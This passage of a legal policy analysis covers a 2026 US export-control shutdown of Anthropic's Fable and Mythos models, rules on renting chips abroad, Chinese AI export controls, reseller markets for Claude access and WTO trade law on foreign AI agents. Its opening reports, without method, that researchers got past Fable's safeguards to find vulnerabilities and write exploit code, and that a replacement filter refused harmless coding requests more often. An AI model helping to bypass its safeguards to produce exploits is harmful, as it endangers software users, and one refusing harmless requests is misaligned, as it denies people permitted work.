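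The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the findings were minor and that other public models could reproduce them. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. If those results are right, a foreign attacker could have done the same work throughout the ban with a Chinese model that the Commerce Department doesn't control.

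On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again to exempt "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable, the safer version, remained unavailable. The government probably cleared Mythos first because it knew which organisations would use the model, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

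The Commerce Department withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The short shutdown gave the government bargaining power, as Italy's ban on ChatGPT had. But Italy had to rely on a foreign company to cooperate, while Anthropic obeyed its own government within hours despite thinking the order was a mistake.

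The shutdown also affected people whose governments had no say in it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence from then on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters to stop chip shipments to particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had covered all foreigners.

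Commerce cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that models with strong hacking abilities could be useful to those services. But that regulation covers only particular countries, so it is hard to see how it justifies cutting off Canadians' access.

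Both grounds also require an export. Commerce could argue that any of three things leaves the country when someone in Toronto uses Fable.

Rozenshtein argues that the model's parameters are the easiest to class as technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so controlling them wouldn't affect ordinary users. It would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Some of those engineers might be needed to repair the safeguards.

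A model's answers do leave the country. The export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. To rely on this theory, Commerce would have to specify which answers it meant and which controlled items they help to make. The letter specified neither, and it applied to the models as a whole, including their help with recipes and spreadsheets.

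The theory that **access itself** is an export fits the letter best but has the least support in law. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. In 2016, the bureau added that being able to see a technology is not the same as receiving it.

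Commerce's best counterargument is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a competitor can copy a model's abilities by using it, access does transfer something valuable. Harvard Law Review's essay responds that the deemed-export rule covers source code but not finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes, with great effort, work back from a finished program to its source code. In any case, distillation would justify a limit on bulk use, or a ban on particular laboratories, more easily than a ban on one engineer in Toronto.

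On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the directive. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that a model's answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects. In its complaint, the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

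Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, which gave Legion what it had asked for. No reported ruling has decided whether the directive was lawful, so the department could still send a similar letter to another company. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish a control based on technical thresholds, which would at least let developers know in advance which models the government considers dangerous.

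### Renting chips instead of buying them

Congress was already considering whether remote access should count as an export, but its main concern was computing power. A Chinese company that can't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip can rent one in another country and use it over the internet.

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, collects evidence that Chinese companies use advanced chips in other countries on a large scale. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on chips in South-East Asia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud company. All of this was legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, and Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States. Tan thinks they preferred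 other countries because American intelligence agencies can see less there.

The Remote Access Security Act would close both routes by treating remote access to controlled technology as an export. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers were, and could face civil or criminal penalties for serving prohibited ones. The House of Representatives passed an early version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and a revised one in January 2026. The bill was still before Congress when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. This weakened the department's legal position, because Congress would have little reason to extend export law to remote access if the law already covered it. In June, two members of Congress introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill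 Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Meanwhile, Commerce used the power it already had over chips. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) has required applicants for some chip licences to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places since January 2026. In August, The Information reported that the department was drafting a broader rule on remote access, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026). Commerce published that rule in November, but said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

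### How the November rule works

The rule that took effect on 19 November regulates the physical sale of chips and doesn't treat renting them as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing-based company counts as Chinese. The licence requirement also applies to anyone who later resells the chips or starts using them for such customers.

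The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 and its B200, a Blackwell chip, about 36,000, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips were B200s, they would total about seven times the limit. Tencent's deal is about 45 times the limit. Data centres networked to work together count as a single data centre.

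Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States can't search a data centre in Malaysia, but it can stop the owner from getting the next generation of chips. Because the rule relies on chip sellers for enforcement, it works best on data centres that want to keep buying from Nvidia and is much weaker against owners who already have enough chips.

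Commerce now also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely transit points for smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file reports. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export system.

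The rule covers data centres overseas, so Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, which the Remote Access Security Act would have controlled. It also exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social networks, and a data centre may struggle to tell whether ByteDance is ranking videos or training a language model. The rule is too new for there to be evidence of how companies are responding.

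The same document formally abolished a Biden-era rule, never enforced, that would have put model parameters on the export control list. The June directive has also been withdrawn, so the United States now controls the chips foreigners use for AI more tightly than the models themselves.

### Are cloud controls worth their cost?

According to Tan, supporters of cloud controls first argue for consistency, because a government gains little by blocking the sale of a chip to a Chinese company if the company can rent the same chip. Renting is enough for training models and analysing intelligence, but not for weapons that need a chip on board.

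Supporters also think the controls would give the United States a bargaining advantage. It has traded export licences for Chinese rare earths, minerals that American industries need, but China has less reason to bargain for chips it can already use remotely. The controls could also protect American AI companies, since Chinese competitors would take longer to match their models. Nvidia disagrees, arguing that foreign developers who work with American chips come to depend on them.

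One of Tan's arguments against the controls is that a threat to cut off computing power loses its force once the government carries it out. Another is that China might retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths after the United States extended its controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, and the US defence industry needs them.

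Data centres in South-East Asia might switch to Chinese chips rather than investigate their customers, although Chinese manufacturers have few chips to export now. Governments there would resent American rules on their soil. The US would also lose a source of intelligence, because American law lets US agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies.

These objections vary in strength. Tan notes that 2,300 chips can adapt an advanced model but not train a new one, so individual renters may not matter much. But Tan's examples of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent show that larger companies rent enough for serious work. The intelligence argument may favour the November rule, because a Chinese company that moves its work from Indonesia to an American data centre becomes easier to watch. Officials can also use a limit as a threat more than once, because they can raise or lower it.

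Retaliation is the hardest objection to answer, because it would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers that have nothing to do with cloud computing. Enforcement is also a serious problem, because a Chinese company can rent through a front company with hidden owners or divide its work among several data centres. A US government watchdog has found that the bureau already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips. Tan suggests checking customers closely only when they are linked to listed companies or rent more than a certain amount. The November rule partly does this, since it does not cover small renters.

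### China controls moving a model, not using it

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely.

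The American directive of June treated an engineer in Toronto who used Fable as the recipient of an export, while the Chinese draft treats a foreign user of a Chinese chatbot as a customer. China's version is much easier to enforce because the ministry deals with a limited number of Chinese companies that want to set up servers abroad, and nobody has to check users' nationality. It also suits China's interests, since its companies keep their foreign customers and the models' parameters stay on servers that Chinese authorities can reach.

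The draft could conflict with European privacy rules. Berlin's privacy regulator wants DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China, and the obvious solution is to run the model on European servers. If DeepSeek's next model were on the restricted list, that would need a licence from Beijing. A European law requiring local processing and a Chinese law restricting deployment abroad could together make it impossible to offer a service legally. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

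### How well can a provider keep people out?

American AI companies also exclude some foreigners by choice. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China. Their experience is the best evidence of how well a provider can screen its users when it has years rather than hours to prepare.

At first, Anthropic restricted access mainly by location, requiring a phone number, payment card and billing address from a supported country. Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic banned any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries, wherever it operates. An executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, so many of these customers had probably been paying openly.

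In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, checks. Anthropic requires the check for certain features or when an account raises suspicion, and may ban a user afterward for having opened the account in an unsupported country.

The Information reported that a founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Anthropic's coding agent in the week the identity checks began, though the checks may not have been the cause. Over the weekend, the founder switched to the coding agent from OpenAI, which also bans users in China but did not require identity documents. As with British age checks, users who were blocked moved to a similar service without the checks, so strict checks by one provider mainly send customers to its competitors. A government that wanted the checks to work would have to impose them on every provider.

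### The resale market

Many users in China buy access to Claude from resellers known as "transfer stations", which hold accounts outside China and pass on their customers' requests. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes resellers trading openly on Chinese shopping sites and public forums. Their customers include professors, students, hobbyists and technology companies.

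Resellers usually charge about one yuan, or 14 US cents, for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar, and some charge only 5% of the official price. Smugglers ordinarily charge extra for the risk, but according to Qian, these resellers can charge less partly because of how they obtain and share accounts, and partly because of what they take from their customers.

A buyer can't verify which model is answering. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for computer security, audited 17 resellers and found that many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. On a medical test, the real Gemini 2.5 scored about 84%, while a service sold under that name scored 37%. Qian says users tend to notice the substitution only on difficult tasks, and then can't prove it. Some resellers also use up more of a customer's credit than the task needs, so their low prices don't always save customers money.

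Resellers can also read and keep everything that passes through their servers. When a programmer uses a coding agent, that can include a company's private code and long records of how the agent solved problems. Such records are useful for training other models. Some Chinese developers say the records are the resellers' real source of profit, and others warn of fraud and blackmail. Qian treats the claims of systematic sales as unverified, but notes that collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin circulate on Hugging Face.

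The trade also harms people who have never used an AI model. It creates demand for identity documents and face scans, which Qian warns criminals can reuse to open bank accounts or borrow money in someone else's name. Many victims are likely to be in poorer countries.

Nobody has a reliable count of the customers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and a White House memo in April put the number used to copy American models at "tens of thousands". In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 20,000 accounts are at most about one in ten thousand, which helps explain why they are hard to find. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April. Qian hints that Chinese users account for some of it, but a small, rich city full of technology companies would rank high anyway.

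Qian relies largely on public discussions and informal conversations, and resellers have reason to exaggerate, so the details may be wrong. The broad picture fits The Information's independent finding that Anthropic's products had done well in China despite the ban.

Neither government can easily close the market. China prohibits offering unregistered AI services, but officials rarely pursue small sellers and, in Qian's judgement, don't much mind if Chinese developers use American models. American officials object but have no power over a reseller's customers in Shenzhen. Anthropic can close accounts, but resellers replace them within hours.

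Resale also takes away some of Anthropic's ability to detect misuse. A provider looks for patterns such as one user asking for the separate parts of a cyberattack on different days. These patterns are much harder to see when a reseller mixes many customers' requests together, and banning the account cuts off everyone who shares it. A person whom Anthropic excluded for living in China may therefore still be using its model without Anthropic knowing who they are.

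### What a state can sort by

States and providers have tried four ways of separating the foreigners they want to exclude from everyone else, with very different results.

| Sorting by | Example | Who must check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent location | Anthropic's and OpenAI's exclusion of China | The provider | Stops casual users; resellers serve many others |
| A company's headquarters | Anthropic's ownership rule; the November chip rule | The provider, or the chip seller and data centre | Workable for large customers with known owners; the chip rule is too new to judge |
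| A list of approved organisations | The Mythos exemption of 26 June | The provider | Partners regained access while the public ban continued |
| Each person's nationality | The directive of 12 June | The provider and every business that builds on the model | Nobody could do it at short notice, so everyone lost access |

A country with a leading AI provider can shut off a model quickly, but it can't sort individual users by nationality unless someone has already collected their identity documents. The Commerce Department seems to have learned this within two weeks. It started with a rule about individuals and ended with a list of organisations, whose foreign employees it let back in without checking their identities.

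With a year's notice, a provider could probably check citizenship, since banks identify millions of customers. But Americans would have to prove their citizenship before asking a chatbot about a rash. Many would choose a service that didn't check, including foreign and open-weight models. Some foreigners would still get through with stolen or borrowed identities.

Agents make it even harder to sort users by nationality. Suppose a Texas company runs a customer service agent on a restricted American model, and a tourist from Brazil asks it to change a hotel booking. The agent passes the request to the model, and the answer goes to a foreigner. The provider can verify the company, and the company can verify its staff, but neither knows the tourist's nationality. A rule that covered the tourist would require almost every public-facing agent in the United States to ask for a passport, while one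 that covered only the company's account would let foreigners use the model through any American business willing to serve them.

How much leakage matters depends on the aim. To stop a hostile intelligence service from using a model to find one serious vulnerability, a state would have to block every account the service uses, and no provider has come close to that. To slow a foreign company that is training a rival model, a state only needs to catch large users, who rent thousands of chips on multi-year contracts and so find it hard to hide their identity from the data centre. A limit on rented chips is therefore more promising than a limit on prompts, although copying a model through many small accounts is an intermediate case.

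Excluding foreigners also harms the country that does it. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A bank in Paris that had built its fraud checks on Fable would have lost them on a Friday evening, with no warning and no one in France to appeal to. It could have switched to another American model the same night, but that model's maker could receive a similar letter. Each use of the power gives foreign customers a reason to keep a Chinese, European or open-weight model ready, which weakens the power.

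## Do trade agreements let a country keep foreign AI agents out?

A country that blocks a foreign AI agent is usually also blocking an import, because a company abroad is selling the agent's work. Nearly every country has promised its trading partners to limit restrictions on imports, and a provider's home government can invoke those promises against licensing requirements, blocks and data localization rules. How far those promises cover AI agents depends largely on lists that governments drew up in the 1990s, before anyone sold AI agents over the internet.

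### How the services agreement works

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) took effect in 1995 and binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It divides trade in services into four "modes", according to who or what crosses the border.

| Mode | What crosses the border | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border supply | Only the service | A German subscribes to an agent that runs in Virginia |
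| 2. Consumption abroad | The customer | A German tourist uses a hotel's agent in Japan |
| 3. Commercial presence | The company | An American provider opens a Munich subsidiary to sell its agent |
| 4. Presence of natural persons | A worker | The provider sends an engineer to Munich to install the agent |

Most foreign agents arrive by cross-border supply (mode 1). The rules on temporary workers (mode 4) cover only human beings, so they don't apply to an agent, even if it does similar work. The line between mode 1 and mode 2 (consumption abroad) is blurred online, since a lawyer could argue that someone who visits a foreign website has gone abroad for the service. Foreign suppliers could profit from that argument because many governments promised more under mode 2 than under mode 1.

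The most-favoured-nation rule bars a country from treating one foreign country's services worse than another's. It covers almost all services, but it allows trade blocs such as the EU and exemptions that members registered when they joined. A law that blocked only Chinese agents would break the rule unless an exception applied.

According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, two other obligations bind a country only in the sectors it has chosen to list. Market access forbids certain kinds of limit, such as a cap on the number of suppliers. National treatment requires a country to treat foreign services no worse than similar domestic ones. For each listed sector, the country states what it promises under each mode, where "none" means it will impose no limits and "unbound" means it promises nothing. According to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), many developing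 countries promised relatively little under mode 1. These countries can close most of their service markets to foreign agents without breaking the GATS, provided they close them to every country alike.

Article XIII, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, exempts services that government agencies buy for their own use from all three obligations, so the bans on DeepSeek on official devices raise little difficulty.

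The GATS protects sellers of services, which leaves out the case that is hardest to police. When a foreign customer sends a foreign agent to a domestic airline's website, the airline is the seller. If the government orders the airline to refuse agents, it is restricting its own country's exports, and the agent's provider can hardly claim to have lost a market there. No WTO panel has ruled on an AI agent, so this is an interpretation of the text.

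### Which list does an agent belong on?

Most countries' lists follow a classification from 1991, which has no entry for AI. The closest is "computer and related services", which includes data processing. But an agent that books flights does a travel agent's work, and one that reviews contracts does a lawyer's. Many governments opened computer services fully and kept legal services mostly closed, so a provider would call its contract-reviewing agent data processing, while the government would call it legal advice. WTO judges have held that a service belongs to only one sector, so at most one of them can be right.

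Trade commitments with old wording can cover new technology. In 2009, the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in WTO disputes, ruled that China's commitment on distributing "sound recordings" included music sold over the internet, although China argued that it had meant physical products such as discs. By that reasoning, "data processing" could include inference. A company that rents out raw access to a model is probably selling data processing, while a company that sells finished financial or legal advice is probably selling advice, whether a person or a model wrote it.

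Some lawyers have asked whether AI is a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that AI can't be classified as "goods" across the board, and analyses national AI rules under the GATS instead. That is convincing for an agent, because the customer receives answers and actions and never owns the model. It is less clear for an open-weight model, because a downloaded file resembles software that used to come on a disk, and countries treated the disk as a good. The WTO split the question between its goods and services councils in 1998 and, as Jose notes, still hasn't settled it.

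### Antigua against the United States

The main ruling on blocking a remote service came from a dispute over American gambling laws. Antigua and Barbuda had licensed online betting companies that got much of their business from the United States. In 2003, it challenged three federal laws that together made it a crime to take bets remotely across borders. According to *Contemporary Problems with the GATS and Internet Gambling* (Turksen and Holder, 2015), it was the smallest developing country to bring such a case against the United States.

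The American list promised full cross-border access for "other recreational services (except sporting)". The US government said it had never meant to include gambling, but the Appellate Body found in 2005 that the list did include it, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. The 1991 classification pointed to a UN product list that put gambling under "other recreational services". A country can thus open a market by accident, and the risk is greater for AI, which the classification didn't mention.

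The United States then argued that its laws set no quota, because they contained no number. The Appellate Body held that a complete ban on remote supply works like a quota of zero, which the market access rule forbids. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)*, contrast this with trade in goods, where a similar rule would fall under an article that forbids treating imports worse than domestic products, and a ban that applied equally to both could be allowed.

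The remaining question was whether the American laws fell under the exceptions in Article XIV, which lets a country break its promises when necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws served those aims, since remote gambling raised concerns about money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. It also found them necessary, rejecting a lower panel's view that the United States should first have negotiated with Antigua.

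The defence failed under the opening words of Article XIV, which forbid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, because the United States could not show that its ban applied equally to everyone. Another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of groups that campaign against WTO rules, describes the Act as waiving the three laws for certain domestic firms.

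The United States could have complied by ending the exemption for horse betting or by opening horse betting to foreigners. Instead, it announced in 2007 that it would withdraw gambling from its list of commitments, which the GATS allows if a country compensates the members affected. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, complained that the compensation would open other American services to WTO rules.

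Antigua put its losses at $3.4 billion a year, and the United States put them at $500,000. The arbitrators awarded $21 million a year, about 0.6% of the claim, because they assumed the United States would have complied in the narrowest way, by opening only horse betting. Antigua is too small to hurt the American economy with tariffs, so the arbitrators let it recover the money by selling American copyrighted works without paying for them, according to InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round In Online Gambling Fight With U.S*. The WTO gave formal permission in 2013. Antigua talked of opening a website to sell the works, but there is no sign that it did.

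### Testing a licence for foreign financial agents

Suppose a country's law lets foreign AI agents give residents financial advice only if the provider has a local licence, appoints a local representative and stores customers' data in the country. An American provider objects, and its government brings a case under the GATS.

A trade case against a country that blocks a foreign financial agent would fail unless the country has listed cross-border financial advice among its trade commitments. The United States, the EU, Japan and other rich economies adopted an optional set of financial commitments that lets foreign companies give advice across borders but generally not act as intermediaries. A foreign agent that recommends a fund would therefore have a right of access, but one that also buys the fund for the customer might not. Switching on a payment tool could turn the same software from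 an adviser into an intermediary.

If the country did make that promise, the American government could try arguing that the law amounts to a quota of zero. A licence that any competent provider can get is not a quota. But if the regulator required a full local office, or never granted a licence to a company abroad, cross-border supply would be impossible, and the law would look much like the American gambling ban. Requiring a local representative is less restrictive, because the provider can stay abroad.

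National treatment is more of a problem for the law, since the three requirements burden foreign providers to different degrees.

| Requirement | Does it disadvantage foreign agents? | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes, if domestic agents need none | Bad advice can ruin customers |
| Representative | Slightly, since a domestic company already has a local address | The regulator needs someone to contact |
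| Data storage | Probably, even if it applies to everyone, because a foreign provider must duplicate its systems | The regulator needs the records |

The country has a strong defence in finance. An annex to the GATS lets governments act "for prudential reasons", including the protection of investors, as long as they don't use this to avoid their commitments. The annex doesn't require a measure to be necessary, so the country wouldn't have to show that no milder rule would work. In a dispute over Argentine rules that ended in 2016, the panel asked for a rational link between a measure and its prudential aim. The licence and the representative would pass that test easily. Local storage would pass if foreign providers had been refusing to hand over records, but would look weaker if they had always answered promptly. Denmark assumes they will answer promptly, and asks companies only for access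 to their accounts.

The greatest risk to the law comes from applying it only to foreign agents. A domestic bank's agent can give equally bad advice, so the government would struggle to explain how licensing only foreign agents protected investors. As with the horse-racing exemption, the aim would be sound but the rule would spare the country's own companies. The country could remove most of the risk by requiring every agent to hold the same licence.

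A country would win without any of these arguments if it had listed nothing, or if it had listed financial advice but defined the agent's work as trading. Most other professions have no prudential exception, so the government would have to rely on Article XIV, which covers aims such as preventing fraud and protecting privacy but requires proof that the restriction is necessary.

### Newer rules on data, servers and source code

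Since the GATS, groups of countries have signed trade agreements with chapters on digital trade. These apply whether or not a country listed a sector in the 1990s, and some deal directly with data localization. The agreements include the CPTPP (the UK and countries around the Pacific), the USMCA (the United States, Mexico and Canada) and RCEP (including China, Japan and much of South-East Asia).

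| Agreement | Restricting data transfers | Requiring local servers | Demanding source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Allowed for a legitimate public policy aim, if the rule is no stricter than required and not disguised protection | Same test | Not as a condition of selling mass-market software |
| USMCA | Same test | Banned, subject only to the agreement's general exceptions | Not as a condition of sale, but a regulator may demand it for a specific investigation |
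| RCEP | Allowed if the country itself considers it necessary for a public policy aim | Same test | No rule |
| EU–UK | Privacy rules allowed if they leave a lawful route for transfers | Banned, with an exception for privacy | Banned, with exceptions for courts and some regulators |

The CPTPP's rules on data and servers would not apply to the imagined finance law, because they exclude financial companies. The USMCA has a separate rule for these companies, under which a country may not require local servers as long as its financial regulators have immediate and continuing access to the data abroad. If Canada passed the law, applying its storage requirement to an American provider that gave Canadian regulators this access would probably violate the USMCA. Canada could keep the law's licence and representative requirements.

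The EU's AI Office can ask for a model's source code when it investigates. A USMCA-style source code clause would allow such a request in a specific case, but not a rule that every provider must hand over its code before selling. Nobody has settled whether a model's parameters count as source code, since no programmer wrote them. The USMCA also protects an "algorithm" expressed in source code, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that covers parameters. Regulators can avoid this dispute by testing a model without receiving a copy, as in the British pilot with Anthropic.

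Agreements that cover only digital trade add promises to cooperate. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, between Chile, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea, commits its members to work towards shared approaches to AI governance and compatible digital identities. An agreement like this would be a natural place to start if countries decide to recognise each other's agent credentials. Under the present text, though, no member could sue another for failing to recognise them.

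Many digital promises are soft in this way. In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a paper for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Sisto and van der Marel counted 537 AI-related provisions in 137 trade agreements. They classed 40% as non-binding, meaning that another country can't enforce them through dispute settlement or can do so only weakly. Few of these provisions concern agents or chatbots, because the data end in 2022 and "AI-related" includes customs duties on downloads, privacy and source code. Every provision on customs duties was binding. Non-binding wording was much more common for data flows and for new subjects such as technical standards, which are closer to what a border control on agents would involve.

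Sisto and van der Marel also estimate that trade in sectors that use a lot of AI is about 13% higher under the binding provisions and 12% higher under the non-binding ones. That would make non-binding provisions nearly as useful to companies, but the two effects are hard to separate because one agreement often contains both kinds. Governments may also sign cooperation clauses with countries whose companies already plan to trade more.

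### The security exception

A government that fears espionage or sabotage through foreign agents may want to rely on Article XIV *bis* of the GATS rather than argue about privacy or morals. The article lets it take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in situations involving nuclear materials, services for the military, or a "war or other emergency in international relations".

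The United States maintains that each country alone decides when the security exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel interpreted the matching words in the goods agreement and held that panels can check whether an emergency exists, although countries have wide freedom in how to respond. In 2022, another panel rejected the United States' claim that an emergency justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

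Bot Populi, an online magazine on digital policy, argues that this exception is far too narrow for AI, since military use of AI isn't confined to wartime and attackers can use it against critical infrastructure in peacetime. This slightly overstates the limits, because the exception can cover emergencies short of war. If a hostile state used agents to attack a country's power grid, the country could probably exclude that state's providers. A country that only suspected a foreign chatbot of collecting personal information would do better to rely on the privacy exception.

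The CPTPP and the USMCA drop the GATS list of situations and let each party take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security. A Canadian ban on a Mexican agent for security reasons would be easier to defend under the USMCA than under the GATS. RCEP even bars members from disputing a data restriction that another member adopts on security grounds. But the countries that most distrust each other's AI, such as the United States and China, have no such agreement between them, so the GATS wording still governs their trade.

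### Tariffs on AI and the e-commerce agreement

A country that doesn't want to ban foreign agents could try to tax them at the border. From 1998, WTO members repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". That promise lapsed in March 2026, at a conference in Cameroon. The United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, and USTR blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking the extension in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). Brazil wanted the usual two-year extension. Turkey has since said it would accept a temporary extension, according to Jose. But a two-day meeting in October again ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

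Members never agreed on what the promise covered. Some developing countries thought it applied only to the signal, so they could still tax the film or software the signal carried. Others, including the EU and Japan, thought it covered the content too. Almost all the value of an AI answer is in its content, so the narrow reading would have let governments tax nearly all of that value.

For now, the lapse changes little for agents. To charge a duty on an agent, a customs office would have to decide what the product is, what it is worth, when it enters and where it comes from. The origin can be hard to determine when, as with the flight-booking agent, the provider is in one country and the servers are in another. VAT avoids this problem because it depends on where the customer lives. Bot Populi cites an estimate that developing countries lost $56 billion in tariffs between 2017 and 2020 because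 of the promise. Jose describes other models in which the duties would raise little revenue. No country is known to have charged such a duty, even though the promise was never enforceable.

Sixty-seven WTO members have written an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between them. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires every member's consent, so in March 2026 the sixty-seven announced interim arrangements for putting it into force outside those rules. India, Pakistan, Brazil and the United States questioned its WTO status in July, as Trade β Blog (2026) reported. In October, the United States criticised the WTO's head for agreeing to keep the official record of ratifications, while the EU defended her (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*, 2026).

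The Agreement on Electronic Commerce negotiated at the WTO would hardly restrict border controls on agents. Its negotiators removed rules on data flows, server location and source code from earlier drafts before they finished the text in 2024. Bot Populi's criticism of those rules still applies to the CPTPP and the USMCA, which contain versions of them.

### Too much room to regulate, or too little?

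Defenders of trade law see it as a check on governments that protect their own companies in the name of safety. Governments are tempted to do this with AI because many want a national champion and few have one. A licence that only foreign agents need, or a storage rule designed around a local cloud company's prices, would help that champion without making anyone safer. On this view, the gambling case shows the system working, because the judges accepted the American aim and objected to the favourable treatment of American racing companies. PACER Plus' *General Agreement on Trade in Services*, an explainer from a Pacific trade pact, stresses that the GATS explicitly recognises governments' right to regulate.

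Critics answer that the zero-quota ruling applies even to bans that treat domestic and foreign suppliers alike. Our World Is Not for Sale points out that the ruling makes any prohibition in a fully open sector a violation, even a ban on dumping toxic waste. The same could apply to the EU AI Act's ban on systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces. If such a system counts as data processing, the ban is a zero quota in a sector the EU has opened. The EU would probably win with a privacy or public morals defence, but it would have to prove that defence, while a complaining country would have to prove only that the ban exists.

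Critics of the GATS are right that an even-handed ban on a dangerous AI service shouldn't need an exception when an even-handed ban on a dangerous toy generally doesn't. Their larger claim, that trade rules prevent governments from regulating, has less support. The United States kept its gambling laws after losing a WTO dispute over them. Italy has kept its order against DeepSeek, though that order looks little like a quota because it rests on one company's handling of data. Trade rules may still have discouraged some laws before anyone proposed them. The lack of cases doesn't rule this out, because laws that were never proposed can't lead to disputes.

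The critics' worry is most practical for clauses on source code. If a regulator must open a specific investigation before it sees any code, it can't easily inspect every high-risk agent in advance. Governments that sign these clauses now are also limiting inspection methods they haven't yet invented.

### American pressure outside the rules

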